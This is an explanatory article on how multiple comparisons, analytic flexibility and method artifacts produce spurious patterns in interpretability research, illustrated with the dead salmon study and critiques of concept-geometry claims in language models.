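# Numerical coincidences in interpretability research and how to guard against them

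## How searching through a model produces patterns by chance

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a large language model until it predicts text well, so its developers do not design its inner workings. Interpretability researchers look inside the model for structure, such as a direction that tracks whether a sentence is true or the days of the week arranged in a ring. Some of the patterns they report hold up, but others come from coincidence or from the method used to find them. Telling these apart is hard because researchers can look in an enormous number of places and measure what they find in several ways.

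### What researchers look at

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. An activation is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers can measure distances and angles between activations. Each layer also contains attention heads, small units that carry information from one token's position to another's.

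A feature is a property of the input that a researcher thinks the network represents, such as the text being in French or the next word needing to be plural. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that combining concepts amounts to adding their vectors and that a more intense concept has a longer vector. It also distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, from a strong version, which covers all of them. The success of several methods supports the weak version, but researchers have shown that the strong version is false for some models.

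A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. For example, a researcher collects activations for a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Researchers often plot only the first two directions, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

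Principal component analysis cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions, but many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than that, with only a few active at a time. Researchers usually respond by using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary with 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4.

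A circuit is a subset of the network's components thought to carry out one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers remove an activation (ablation) or replace it with one from another input (patching) and see how the output changes.

### The arithmetic of a search

A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 heads. An analyst who scores each head with five measures to find which ones respond to some property of the text runs 5,120 tests. At the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, a test passes one time in twenty when there is no real effect, so about 256 tests would pass even if no head were related to the property.

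The chance of at least one false positive among M independent tests at threshold α is 1 − (1 − α)^M. With α at 0.05, this chance passes one half at 14 tests and reaches 99.4% at 100. With 5,120 tests, the chance of no false positives is about 1 in 10^114. Tests inside a real model are not independent, since heads share inputs and measures overlap. This dependence changes the probability of at least one false positive, but the expected number is still 256. It also makes false positives cluster, so results in neighbouring layers seem to confirm one another.

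The same problem arose earlier in brain imaging. A functional MRI scan divides the head into small cubes called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan, and the analyst tests each one for a change in signal while the subject does a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, using an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001 and requiring at least three adjoining voxels to pass together. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller region in its spinal column passed.

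A threshold of 0.001 applied to 130,000 voxels lets through about 130 by chance. The rule about adjoining voxels helps less than one would expect, because neighbouring voxels carry similar noise. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections, no active voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. Of 260 imaging studies of the relevant kind published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 reported no correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

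One of the two corrections limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives roughly 0.00001 for the 5,120 tests above. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than the chosen rate times its rank divided by M, and accepts that result and all those before it. It misses fewer real effects than the Bonferroni correction. For both corrections, M must include every test that was run, not just those reported.

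Researchers usually publish only the best result of a search. If M scores are noise with standard deviation σ, the largest will be roughly σ√(2 ln M). This gives 2.1σ for ten scores, 4.1σ for 5,120, and 5.8σ for a dictionary of 16 million entries. (The formula runs high; for 5,120 independent normal scores, the expected maximum is about 3.7σ.) Suppose the scores are correlations over 100 prompts, where chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.1. The best of 5,120 heads with no real effect will then show a correlation of around 0.36, which would look like a real effect in a figure.

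Because the logarithm grows slowly, real findings can still stand out from chance after a very large search. A score of 10σ would take about 5 × 10^21 tests to reach by luck, and nobody has run that many. An analyst can usually shrink σ, and so raise the score of a real effect, by running more prompts. But many of the most attractive claims concern a small set of concepts, such as the twelve months, and more prompts don't enlarge that set.

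Selection also inflates real effects. When an analyst picks the layer with the highest probe accuracy and reports that accuracy, the figure is partly due to favorable noise. Bennett and colleagues treat this as an error separate from multiple comparisons. The analyst can avoid it by picking the layer on one set of inputs and measuring its accuracy on another.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test makes weaker assumptions about the noise than the formulas above. The analyst keeps the activations as they are, shuffles the labels K times, and recomputes the score after each shuffle. If b of the shuffled scores are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b) / (K + 1). The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. If none of 999 shuffled scores is as extreme as the real one, the p-value is 0.001.

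Many programs return b / K instead, which can be exactly zero. In *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), Phipson and Smyth find that most published permutation p-values are too small by about one divided by the number of shuffles. This small error matters when zeros go into a correction for multiple comparisons, because a zero passes any threshold. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the extra 1 is exact when the shuffles are all different arrangements and none of them repeats the original.

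A p-value from K shuffles cannot be lower than 1 / (K + 1), so an analyst needs at least 102,399 shuffles to clear the Bonferroni threshold for 5,120 tests. Repeating the whole search after each shuffle requires fewer shuffles. The analyst reruns all 5,120 tests each time, keeps only the highest score, and compares the real highest score with that collection. The collection shows how high the same search would score in data without the effect, and it automatically accounts for the overlap between tests. The shuffle must preserve the structure of the data. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so if the label belongs to the document, the analyst should shuffle whole documents.

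### A coincidence with constants

An analyst can also search through explanations instead of parts of the model. For example, they might measure a single ratio, such as one between two distances in activation space, get 1.62, and think of the golden ratio.

Suppose 200 simple expressions in π, e, the golden ratio and the square root of 2 have values between 0.1 and 10. This is a modest number, since raising each of the four constants to a whole-number power from −2 to 2 and multiplying the results gives 625 products, most of them in that range. On a logarithmic scale, the range has length ln 100, or about 4.6, and a margin of 1% on either side of an expression has length of about 0.02. If the expressions and a measured ratio all fall at random along this scale, the probability that the ratio lies within 1% of at least one expression is 1 − (1 − 0.02/4.6)^200, or about 58%. If the expressions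 are evenly spaced instead, hardly any of the margins overlap and the probability rises to about 87%.

Demanding a match within 0.1% brings the 58% down to about 8%. An analyst who has ten ratios to try is back at 58%.

Physicists have long dealt with numerical coincidences, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to score them in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*. He counts the correct significant digits of a formula and subtracts its complexity, also in digits, where complexity is the negative logarithm of the probability of coming across that expression. A formula that gets four digits right scores zero if writing it down took four digits' worth of choices.

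Good tried this on seven formulas for the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which is about 1836.153. Only one had a positive score, 6π⁵, which Lenz published in 1951. It gives 1836.118, which is correct to 4.7 digits, and its complexity is 3.8. The most accurate of the seven was correct to 6.2 digits but had the worst score, because its complexity was 11.0. Good gave one of his own earlier formulas a score of −4.4. The scores are rough because the complexities rest partly on his personal sense of which numbers are simple, as he admits. Lenz's formula agreed with the measurements of its day, but later measurements showed that it was wrong by some 900 standard errors.

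Good thought some such patterns had value, and one of his examples was William Prout's 1815 suggestion that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. In a modern table of 49 elements, 27 weights lie within 0.1 of a whole number, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Prout's rule is false as an exact law, but the excess still needs explaining. The excess is persuasive because we can compare it with chance, and we can do that only because the table also includes the elements that don't fit.

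### Choices that leave no trace

The calculations so far assume that M is known. In practice, analysts make dozens of small decisions, such as which layer and token position to use, whether to subtract the mean, and which examples to drop as outliers. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,024 pairs. Published papers seldom list all the alternatives tried.

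In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much a researcher's freedom to make ordinary choices about data and analysis raises the false-positive rate. They simulated a researcher making such choices in experiments with no real effect, using 15,000 samples for each scenario.

| What the researcher may do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
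| Add ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions, or not | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment with an impossible conclusion. According to their dates of birth, students who heard the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another tune (p = 0.040). Every statement in the short write-up was true, but it left out a third song and ten further questions. It also didn't mention that the experimenters had checked the results after every ten or so participants, with no rule for when to stop, or that the effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

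Simmons and colleagues argue that researchers who face an ambiguous choice and hope for a result tend to conclude, sincerely, that the choice that produced the result was the right one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later wrote that many researchers they knew, including themselves, readily admitted to dropping measures or conditions. They had considered correcting the threshold for these choices but decided against it because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding.

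Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when the researcher runs only one analysis. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths test when its problems concern health care or the military. The theory can explain an effect found only among men, who may be more ideological, or only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, sees one of these patterns, tests it once and reports p < 0.05. But a p-value describes what would happen over repeated samples, and in other samples this researcher would have run a different test. The chance of a false positive therefore depends on how many different results the researcher would have counted as success.

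The same thing could happen in interpretability. Suppose a researcher expects the months to form a ring, finds that the first principal component tracks word frequency, and sees the ring in the second and third. Leaving out the first component is reasonable, but several other choices would also have been reasonable if the ring had appeared elsewhere. Preregistration, which means fixing the analysis in writing before seeing the results, prevents the results from influencing these choices. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise, as is true of some interpretability results.

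Nobody seems to have measured how common any of this is in interpretability. In psychology, Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. A search found no comparable count of unreported analyses in interpretability. The nearest work measures other things. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) audited interpretability projects by running their code; checks of execution quality failed 60% of the time and checks of consistency 27.3%. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits does not hold up when the analysis is changed in defensible ways. This shows that the choice of analysis can change the conclusion, but not how often researchers have exploited that freedom.

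Reading papers more carefully will not reveal the missing figure. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents with opposed beliefs analyse the same data, and 86% of the resulting reports passed a methodological review. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) re-examined published empirical papers and found one that had used the only sample, out of several variants, whose result crossed the 5% threshold. *When AI Analysts Disagree* does not infer selective reporting from this, since there may have been a good reason for the choice.

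### Three explanations for a suspicious pattern

A striking pattern can mislead in more than one way, and one of them is that it turned up by chance during a search through many analyses. Such a pattern tends to disappear on fresh data, and counting all the analyses that were run shows how unsurprising it was.

A method artifact is a pattern that the analysis would produce in almost any data. For example, principal components are at right angles because the method defines them that way, so a right angle between two of them reveals nothing about the network. Other artifacts are harder to spot. Counting the analyses doesn't help, because an artifact can appear in a single planned test with a tiny p-value, and again in every new dataset. Researchers can expose an artifact with a null model, which applies the same method to data that lack the claimed structure but otherwise resemble the original.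 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that interpretability has a deeper problem than the dead salmon study did, because standard methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and the same internal activity is often compatible with several contradictory explanations.

The third possibility is that the pattern is real and comes from the training text. If newspapers mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones, a network that learns which words occur together will place neighbouring cities close together, and its activations will contain a rough map. The map will survive statistical corrections, fresh prompts and a test that shuffles the city names, and it will probably appear in other networks trained on similar text. But the map alone doesn't show that the network has learned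 geography, or that it uses the map to answer questions about distance. A researcher can test the first claim by checking whether simple counts of which words occur together yield the same map, and the second by ablating the map and checking whether the answers about distance get worse.

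## Right angles and simplices among word categories

Claims that meaning has a geometry go back to word embeddings, the vectors that programs such as word2vec compute for each word from the words that appear near it. In the early 2010s, researchers found that arithmetic on these vectors seemed to solve analogies. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was close to the vector for "queen", as if a single direction represented the change from male to female.

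The standard test of such analogies excluded the three input words as possible answers. In 2016 the linguist Tal Linzen showed that the method's success depended heavily on this rule. The rule matters because "king" − "man" + "woman" can land close to "king". The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose all the word vectors have length 1 and "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.8. The difference between them then has length 0.63, so the sum is only 0.63 from "king", and "queen" has to be closer than that to be chosen instead. With "king" excluded, the answer is likely to be one of its neighbours, and "queen" may well be the nearest of them anyway.

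A fair test needs a baseline that does not use the analogy. The analyst can leave out "man" and "woman", look up the nearest neighbour of "king", and count how often this kind of lookup gives the right answer. Analogies are evidence of a shared direction only if they do better than this baseline. The rule against returning an input word also affects claims about bias. A program asked to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" cannot return "doctor", however similar the vectors are.

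### Angles in the output layer

A large language model ends with an unembedding layer, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model computes a context vector λ from the text so far and takes its inner product with each token's unembedding vector γ. An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and it is zero when the vectors are at right angles. The probability of token y is exp(λ·γ(y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and its vectors have 2,048 dimensions.

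These probabilities do not determine the angles between unembedding vectors. If an analyst multiplies every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, every prediction stays the same, but the angles can change. For example, a suitable A turns a 45° angle into a right angle. Anyone who claims that two concepts are at right angles therefore needs to justify the choice of coordinates.

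Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, measure angles with a "causal inner product", which some of them had defined in earlier work. It uses coordinates in which two concepts are at right angles if they can vary independently, as the language of a sentence and the sex of its subject can. They estimate these coordinates by whitening the vocabulary's unembedding vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector from each one, then rescales them along each principal component until the spread is the same in every direction.

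Whitening pushes vectors towards right angles. After whitening, a token's squared inner products with the whole vocabulary average to its own squared length, whatever the model has learned. If tokens have similar lengths, the typical cosine between two of them is about 1/√2048, or 0.022, the same as for random directions. But whitening determines only this average, so pairs such as "dog" and "cat" can still be close together.

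### The two claims

Park and colleagues define each concept's vector by the tokens that belong to the concept. The ideal "animal" vector should have the same inner product with every animal token and an inner product of zero with every other token. Adding it to a context's vector then makes animals more likely without favouring dogs over cats. The definition also sets the vector's length equal to the length of each animal token's projection onto it.

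If such vectors exist, the "animal" vector must be at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal":

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

The vector for "animal" is at right angles to "mammal" minus "animal", because adding "animal" should leave the odds of a mammal against some other animal unchanged, while adding the difference vector changes those odds. By the same argument, "animal" is also at right angles to "mammal" minus "bird". The vector for a narrower concept is thus the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular refinement.

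The other claim concerns sets of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. Park and colleagues prove that if the model can give the alternatives any combination of probabilities, the alternatives' vectors form a simplex, a generalisation of the triangle and the tetrahedron. Three alternatives with vectors on a single line would break this condition, because any movement along the line that raised the probability of one would also change the relative odds of the other two.

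Both proofs assume ideal vectors, which Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce exactly. To see how close Gemma-2B comes, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, to look for a direction along which the category's words had a high average and little spread. They fitted each direction on 70% of the category's words and tested it on the rest.

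On a scale where the average fitted word scores 1, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words scored close to 0. The cosine between each parent and the difference between child and parent was also close to 0. Results for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a concept vector to the context. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal tokens against plant tokens by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. The second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, however, so the odds shifted by a factor of three or more for many individual pairs. Adding a vector changes the log-odds by the same amount for every text, and that amount is the inner product of the vector and the difference between two token vectors. The calculation therefore restates the geometry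 and does not test how the model processes text.

The paper by Park and colleagues won the best paper award at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and a later version was among the 1.8% of submissions chosen for a talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

### Nonsense categories

Critics reran the published code on words they expected to have no such structure. They had ChatGPT list emotions under headings such as joy and sadness, then make up five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. The plots looked much like those for animals, with the same right angles and simplices, even when the critics replaced Gemma's trained unembedding matrix with a random one.

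The critics explained this with a toy vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They assumed that whitening had put the six token vectors at right angles, and we can give each vector length 1. In an invented hierarchy, tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

The vector for "blegg" has to have equal inner products with a, b and c and none with the others. With the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, it is the average (a + b + c)/3. The vector for "lant" is just a. Then:

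- blegg · lant = 1/3, because only the a in the average contributes.
- blegg · blegg = 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3.
- blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, the predicted right angle.

Similarly, "blegg" and "blegg" minus "rube" are both at right angles to "lant" minus "nant". The critics wrote "blegg" as the sum a + b + c without dividing by three, which would give 1 − 3 = −2 on the last line, but their conclusion holds once the sum is divided by three. All the predicted right angles appear, although the categories are meaningless and the model has learned nothing about them.

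The exact version of this argument needs at least as many dimensions as tokens, and Gemma-2B has 125 tokens for every dimension. For real models, the critics rely on an approximation. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In 2,048 dimensions, even the largest of a million such cosines would be about 0.12. Random token vectors are therefore close enough to perpendicular for the invented hierarchy to work approximately.

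The artifact comes from combining nearly perpendicular tokens with categories that share words. If the parent and child were instead unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine between the parent and the difference between child and parent would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The blegg example gives zero because the lant is also one of the bleggs, so its token contributes to the blegg vector. Any sublist of the parent's words would give the same result.

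Shared words also explain why the nonsense plots look so tidy. If a category consists of 100 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, each member contributes to the category's average and so scores about 1 along it, while outsiders score about 0. The standard deviation in both groups is about √(100/2048), or 0.22, so they hardly overlap. Another hundred words from the same nonsense category would score around 0, but the plots include none. Park and colleagues also fitted the vectors for their animal plots to every word in each category and then plotted those same words.

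The simplices are even weaker evidence. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never line up in either way. Park replied that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length, which leads naturally to such shapes, and that the prediction to check is that the tokens gather at the corners. That prediction is more substantive, but for the reason just given it has to be tested on held-out words. Another researcher replaced ChatGPT's nonsense lists with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and still got simplices, although they were smaller than the one for animals.

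The critics' emotion plot is also flawed, because it shows joy words in the plane of the "sadness" and "emotion" vectors without an estimated vector for "joy". The critics expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and took the right angle they saw between them as a sign that whitening destroys meaning. When Park estimated vectors for both joy and sadness, the cosine between them was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors, so they are neither perpendicular nor opposite. This fits the idea that the two share a component because both are emotions.

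### Shuffled vectors across WordNet

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a second version of the paper added two. One replaces each parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines then move far from zero, as expected from the figure of −0.71 for unrelated vectors. This result rules out the simplest objection, that any vectors in a high-dimensional space would pass the test. The baseline doesn't control for shared words, because a random parent usually has few words in common with the child.

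For the other baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. The words under "mammal" might then receive the vectors of "sandwich" and "France", but every mammal word was still an animal word. The shuffled vectors also produced cosines near zero, as the critics' argument implies, so the right angles in that form of the test were not evidence of meaning.

Park and colleagues then picked a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so some of the words used to compute a child's vector were no longer used for its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

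A rough calculation accounts for the −0.2. Suppose the tokens are nearly perpendicular and each concept vector is the average of its words. A word in the child's sample now has a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample, so the inner product of child and parent falls to 0.7 times the parent's squared length. If the parent category has twice as many words as the child, the cosine is −0.3/√1.6, or about −0.24. So shuffled vectors pass the original test because the child and parent samples share words, and they do worse as fewer words are shared.

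Gemma's real vectors don't depend on the shared words. Animal words left out of the sample used to build the "animal" vector still score about as high on it as the words included. This counters the objection that any word lists would give the same result, and is good evidence that Gemma's output layer groups words by category.

The predicted right angle is weaker evidence of hierarchy than the similarity between sibling categories. When concept vectors are averages, the right angle means only that the average mammal scores the same on the "animal" vector as the average animal. A group of similar words should pass this test whenever the smaller group inside it is typical of the whole, whether or not the two are related as kind and subkind. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", however, can resemble each other without sharing any words. Park and colleagues found that the cosines between concept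 vectors, including those of siblings, followed distances in WordNet. After shuffling, siblings were nearly at right angles.

The new baselines do not change the evidence for the simplices, because Park and colleagues did not compare the shapes formed by held-out words with those formed by held-out nonsense.

### Hierarchy from word counts

The output layer may really reflect the WordNet hierarchy, but Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that this needs no special mechanism for hierarchy. Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism".

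They measured this in English Wikipedia, counting words within 16 places of each other and giving closer pairs more weight. For words i and j with frequencies P_i and P_j and joint frequency P_ij, their score is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

The score is zero if two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and it can't exceed 2. On average it falls steeply with the number of steps d between the words in a simplified WordNet tree. The fitted curve, 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), gives 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.01 at four.

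Earlier work showed that word2vec's vectors come approximately from the leading eigenvectors of such a table of scores. Each eigenvector is a pattern of positive and negative values across the words, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the vectors lies along that pattern. Nava and Wyart prove what these patterns look like when the scores depend only on distance in a symmetric tree and fall as that distance grows.

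A tree of seven words is small enough to work through. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The fitted curve gives these leading eigenvalues:

| Pattern across the seven words | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

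The split between plants and animals ranks above the finer splits because it involves more words. The three plant words reinforce one another, as do the three animal words, whereas the split between "bird" and "fish" involves only two words. In larger trees, each broad division likewise ranks above the narrower ones beneath it. Principal component analysis will therefore recover the tree from the top down, even though its only input is a table of how often pairs of words occur together.

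Nava and Wyart tested this on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting words. They compared the leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts with those of Gemma-2B's unembeddings and of word2vec-style vectors that they computed directly from the Wikipedia scores, without training word2vec. Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than they did after a shuffle of the whole vocabulary. They also matched it better than after a stricter shuffle that kept each tree's 15 vectors and only changed their positions in it. The result for Gemma also held without whitening, which critics had suspected most.

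They then ran Park and colleagues' right-angle test, with its separate 70% samples, on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The cosines again clustered near zero, and using random parents again moved them away from zero. The angles were not exactly 90 degrees, even though these vectors contain no noise. Park and colleagues derive exact right angles from what a concept vector ought to do, but co-occurrence produces approximate ones as a by-product.

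The vectors in this last test contain the WordNet tree by construction, because the curve that produced them took the tree's distances as input. The test therefore shows only that a decline with distance is enough to produce the right angles. The evidence that ordinary text has such a decline comes from the Wikipedia counts. The theory uses only the average of those counts, ignoring the scatter of individual pairs around it. It also assumes symmetric trees, and WordNet's trees are not symmetric.

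Even so, a pattern that appears in vectors made from word counts, with no language model involved, can't by itself be evidence that a language model has a dedicated way of representing hierarchy. Nava and Wyart describe the geometry as real, robust and possibly useful to the model, but say it didn't arise because it was useful. They relate it to work that derives other shapes from the same statistics, including circles for the months and the parallelogram of "king", "man", "woman" and "queen". If that work is right, the analogies have a real basis in the text, even though the rule inflated their scores.

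Evidence from the output layer can't show whether a model uses the hierarchy. Park and colleagues' whitening method applies only to that layer. Nava and Wyart found that the match with their theory was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model, though still better than chance. As *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, the whitening method is also limited to concepts whose members are single tokens. It therefore can't place Babe Ruth among the baseball players. That paper instead learns a linear map from a narrower concept's activation at an earlier layer to the broader concept's activation at a later one. It treats recovering or steering the broader concept as one kind of evidence, and sets a harder causal test of whether an edit to one concept produces changes that fit the rest of the hierarchy.

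## Parallelograms and regional clusters among learned features

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet and measured the angles between them. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features, so no one chooses the concepts in advance. Each feature has an encoder, which computes how strongly the feature is active on a given input, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Researchers can scale the decoder vectors to length 1 and look for shapes in the resulting cloud of points.

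In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched such clouds at three scales. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, mostly with dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They reported parallelograms of related concepts ("crystals"), large groups of features that fire on the same kinds of document ("lobes"), and a power law in the shape of the whole cloud. The evidence for some of these findings is much better than for others.

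### Crystals

If adding the same vector to each country gave its capital, then Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern would form a parallelogram. If the two country-to-capital differences were parallel but unequal in length, the four points would form a trapezoid. Li and colleagues computed the difference between every pair of vectors and clustered the differences, expecting each cluster to match one relation.

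This search "found mostly noise" among the autoencoder's features. Li and colleagues then turned to the model's own activations for word pairs from an existing dataset of relations, but the candidate shapes there were also far from parallelograms. The differences varied most along a direction that tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. They treated such directions as distractors and removed them by applying linear discriminant analysis, the method Park and colleagues had adapted, to word pairs grouped by relation. This made the parallelograms much cleaner.

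The clean examples are therefore activations for chosen words, although the abstract describes the crystals as occurring among the autoencoder's features. The journal version, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), concludes more cautiously that crystals "may be revealed" by removing distractors. Neither version compares the number or quality of the crystals with what chance would produce.

Linear discriminant analysis also makes groups look tighter by design. Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions. If there are fewer word pairs than that and their differences are linearly independent, some projection puts all the differences in each group on a single point. Such a projection exists even when the groups are random. The tidier shapes are evidence only if they also appear for word pairs that were not used to fit the projection.

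### How many parallelograms to expect

Four points can form two pairs in three ways, so N points give about N⁴/8 candidate parallelograms. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 9 × 10^15 candidates, and doubling the dictionary multiplies that number by 16. With so many candidates, some will be close to parallelograms by chance, but how many depends heavily on the number of dimensions. The table counts the candidates whose two sides are within 26° of parallel (a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9), assuming the points are scattered evenly in all directions.

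| Dimensions | Near-parallel pairs of sides expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| 20 | 250 million |
| 40 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.002 |

In 2,304 dimensions, the best of all 9 × 10^15 candidates would have a cosine of only about 0.18. The fourth-power growth in the number of candidates therefore guarantees near-parallelograms when the cloud occupies a few dozen dimensions or fewer, but has almost no effect when the cloud fills all 2,304.

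Real features are spread unevenly through the space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that autoencoders split curved structures into many local, partly redundant features. Suppose two families each contain 50 nearly identical features. The lines from features in the first family to features in the second are then almost parallel to one another. They form about three million long, thin near-parallelograms, none of which expresses a relation such as country to capital. Projecting the features onto a few directions before searching for parallelograms adds many more.

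To count parallelograms fairly, an analyst would fix the cutoff in advance, leave out near-duplicates, and include every quadruple that passes. The analyst would then repeat the whole procedure, including any projection, on synthetic clouds with the same number of points, the same spread along each principal component, and similar clustering.

Finding more parallelograms than expected would still not show that they express relations. To test this, the analyst can keep the countries and capitals where they are and shuffle which capital is paired with which country. If the lines from Austria to Bern and from Switzerland to Vienna are as parallel as those between the correct pairs, the parallelograms show only that countries lie in one region and capitals in another. A similar effect made the word analogy results look better than they were.

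### Lobes

The lobes have stronger support, partly because Li and colleagues defined them without using the features' positions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which features of a layer-12 autoencoder fired in each block of 256 tokens. They then divided the features into groups based on how strongly each pair fired together. With two groups, one fires mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group splits roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. In a two-dimensional map of the decoder vectors, the groups occupy visibly different regions.

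This analysis required choosing a layer, block length, firing threshold, number of groups and measure of how strongly features tend to fire together. Li and colleagues tried five measures and reported significance for the one that best matched the features' positions, the phi coefficient, which is an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Choosing the measure this way inflates the match. But a lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures, so that finding doesn't depend on which of them is used.

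They tested the match between firing and position in two ways. First, they regrouped the features by the cosines between decoder vectors and measured the mutual information between the two clusterings, which is how much a feature's group in one reveals about its group in the other. The mutual information was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on a held-out 20% of features. It beat the same kind of classifier trained on random vectors by 74 standard deviations.

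These figures measure how certain it is that a link exists, but they are a poor guide to its strength. If 16,384 features were split into two equal groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to a mutual information of only about 6% of its maximum. With ten equal groups, it would be about 16%. Quadrupling the number of features while keeping the same overlap would roughly quadruple the number of standard deviations.

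Both comparisons destroy every link between firing and position, so beating them shows only that some link exists. The autoencoder itself is one ordinary source of a link, because a feature's encoder usually points in roughly the same direction as its decoder vector, so features with similar decoder vectors tend to respond to similar inputs. Firing frequency is another, since an appendix by Li and colleagues shows that it is related to position. A stricter test would shuffle positions only among features that fire about equally often.

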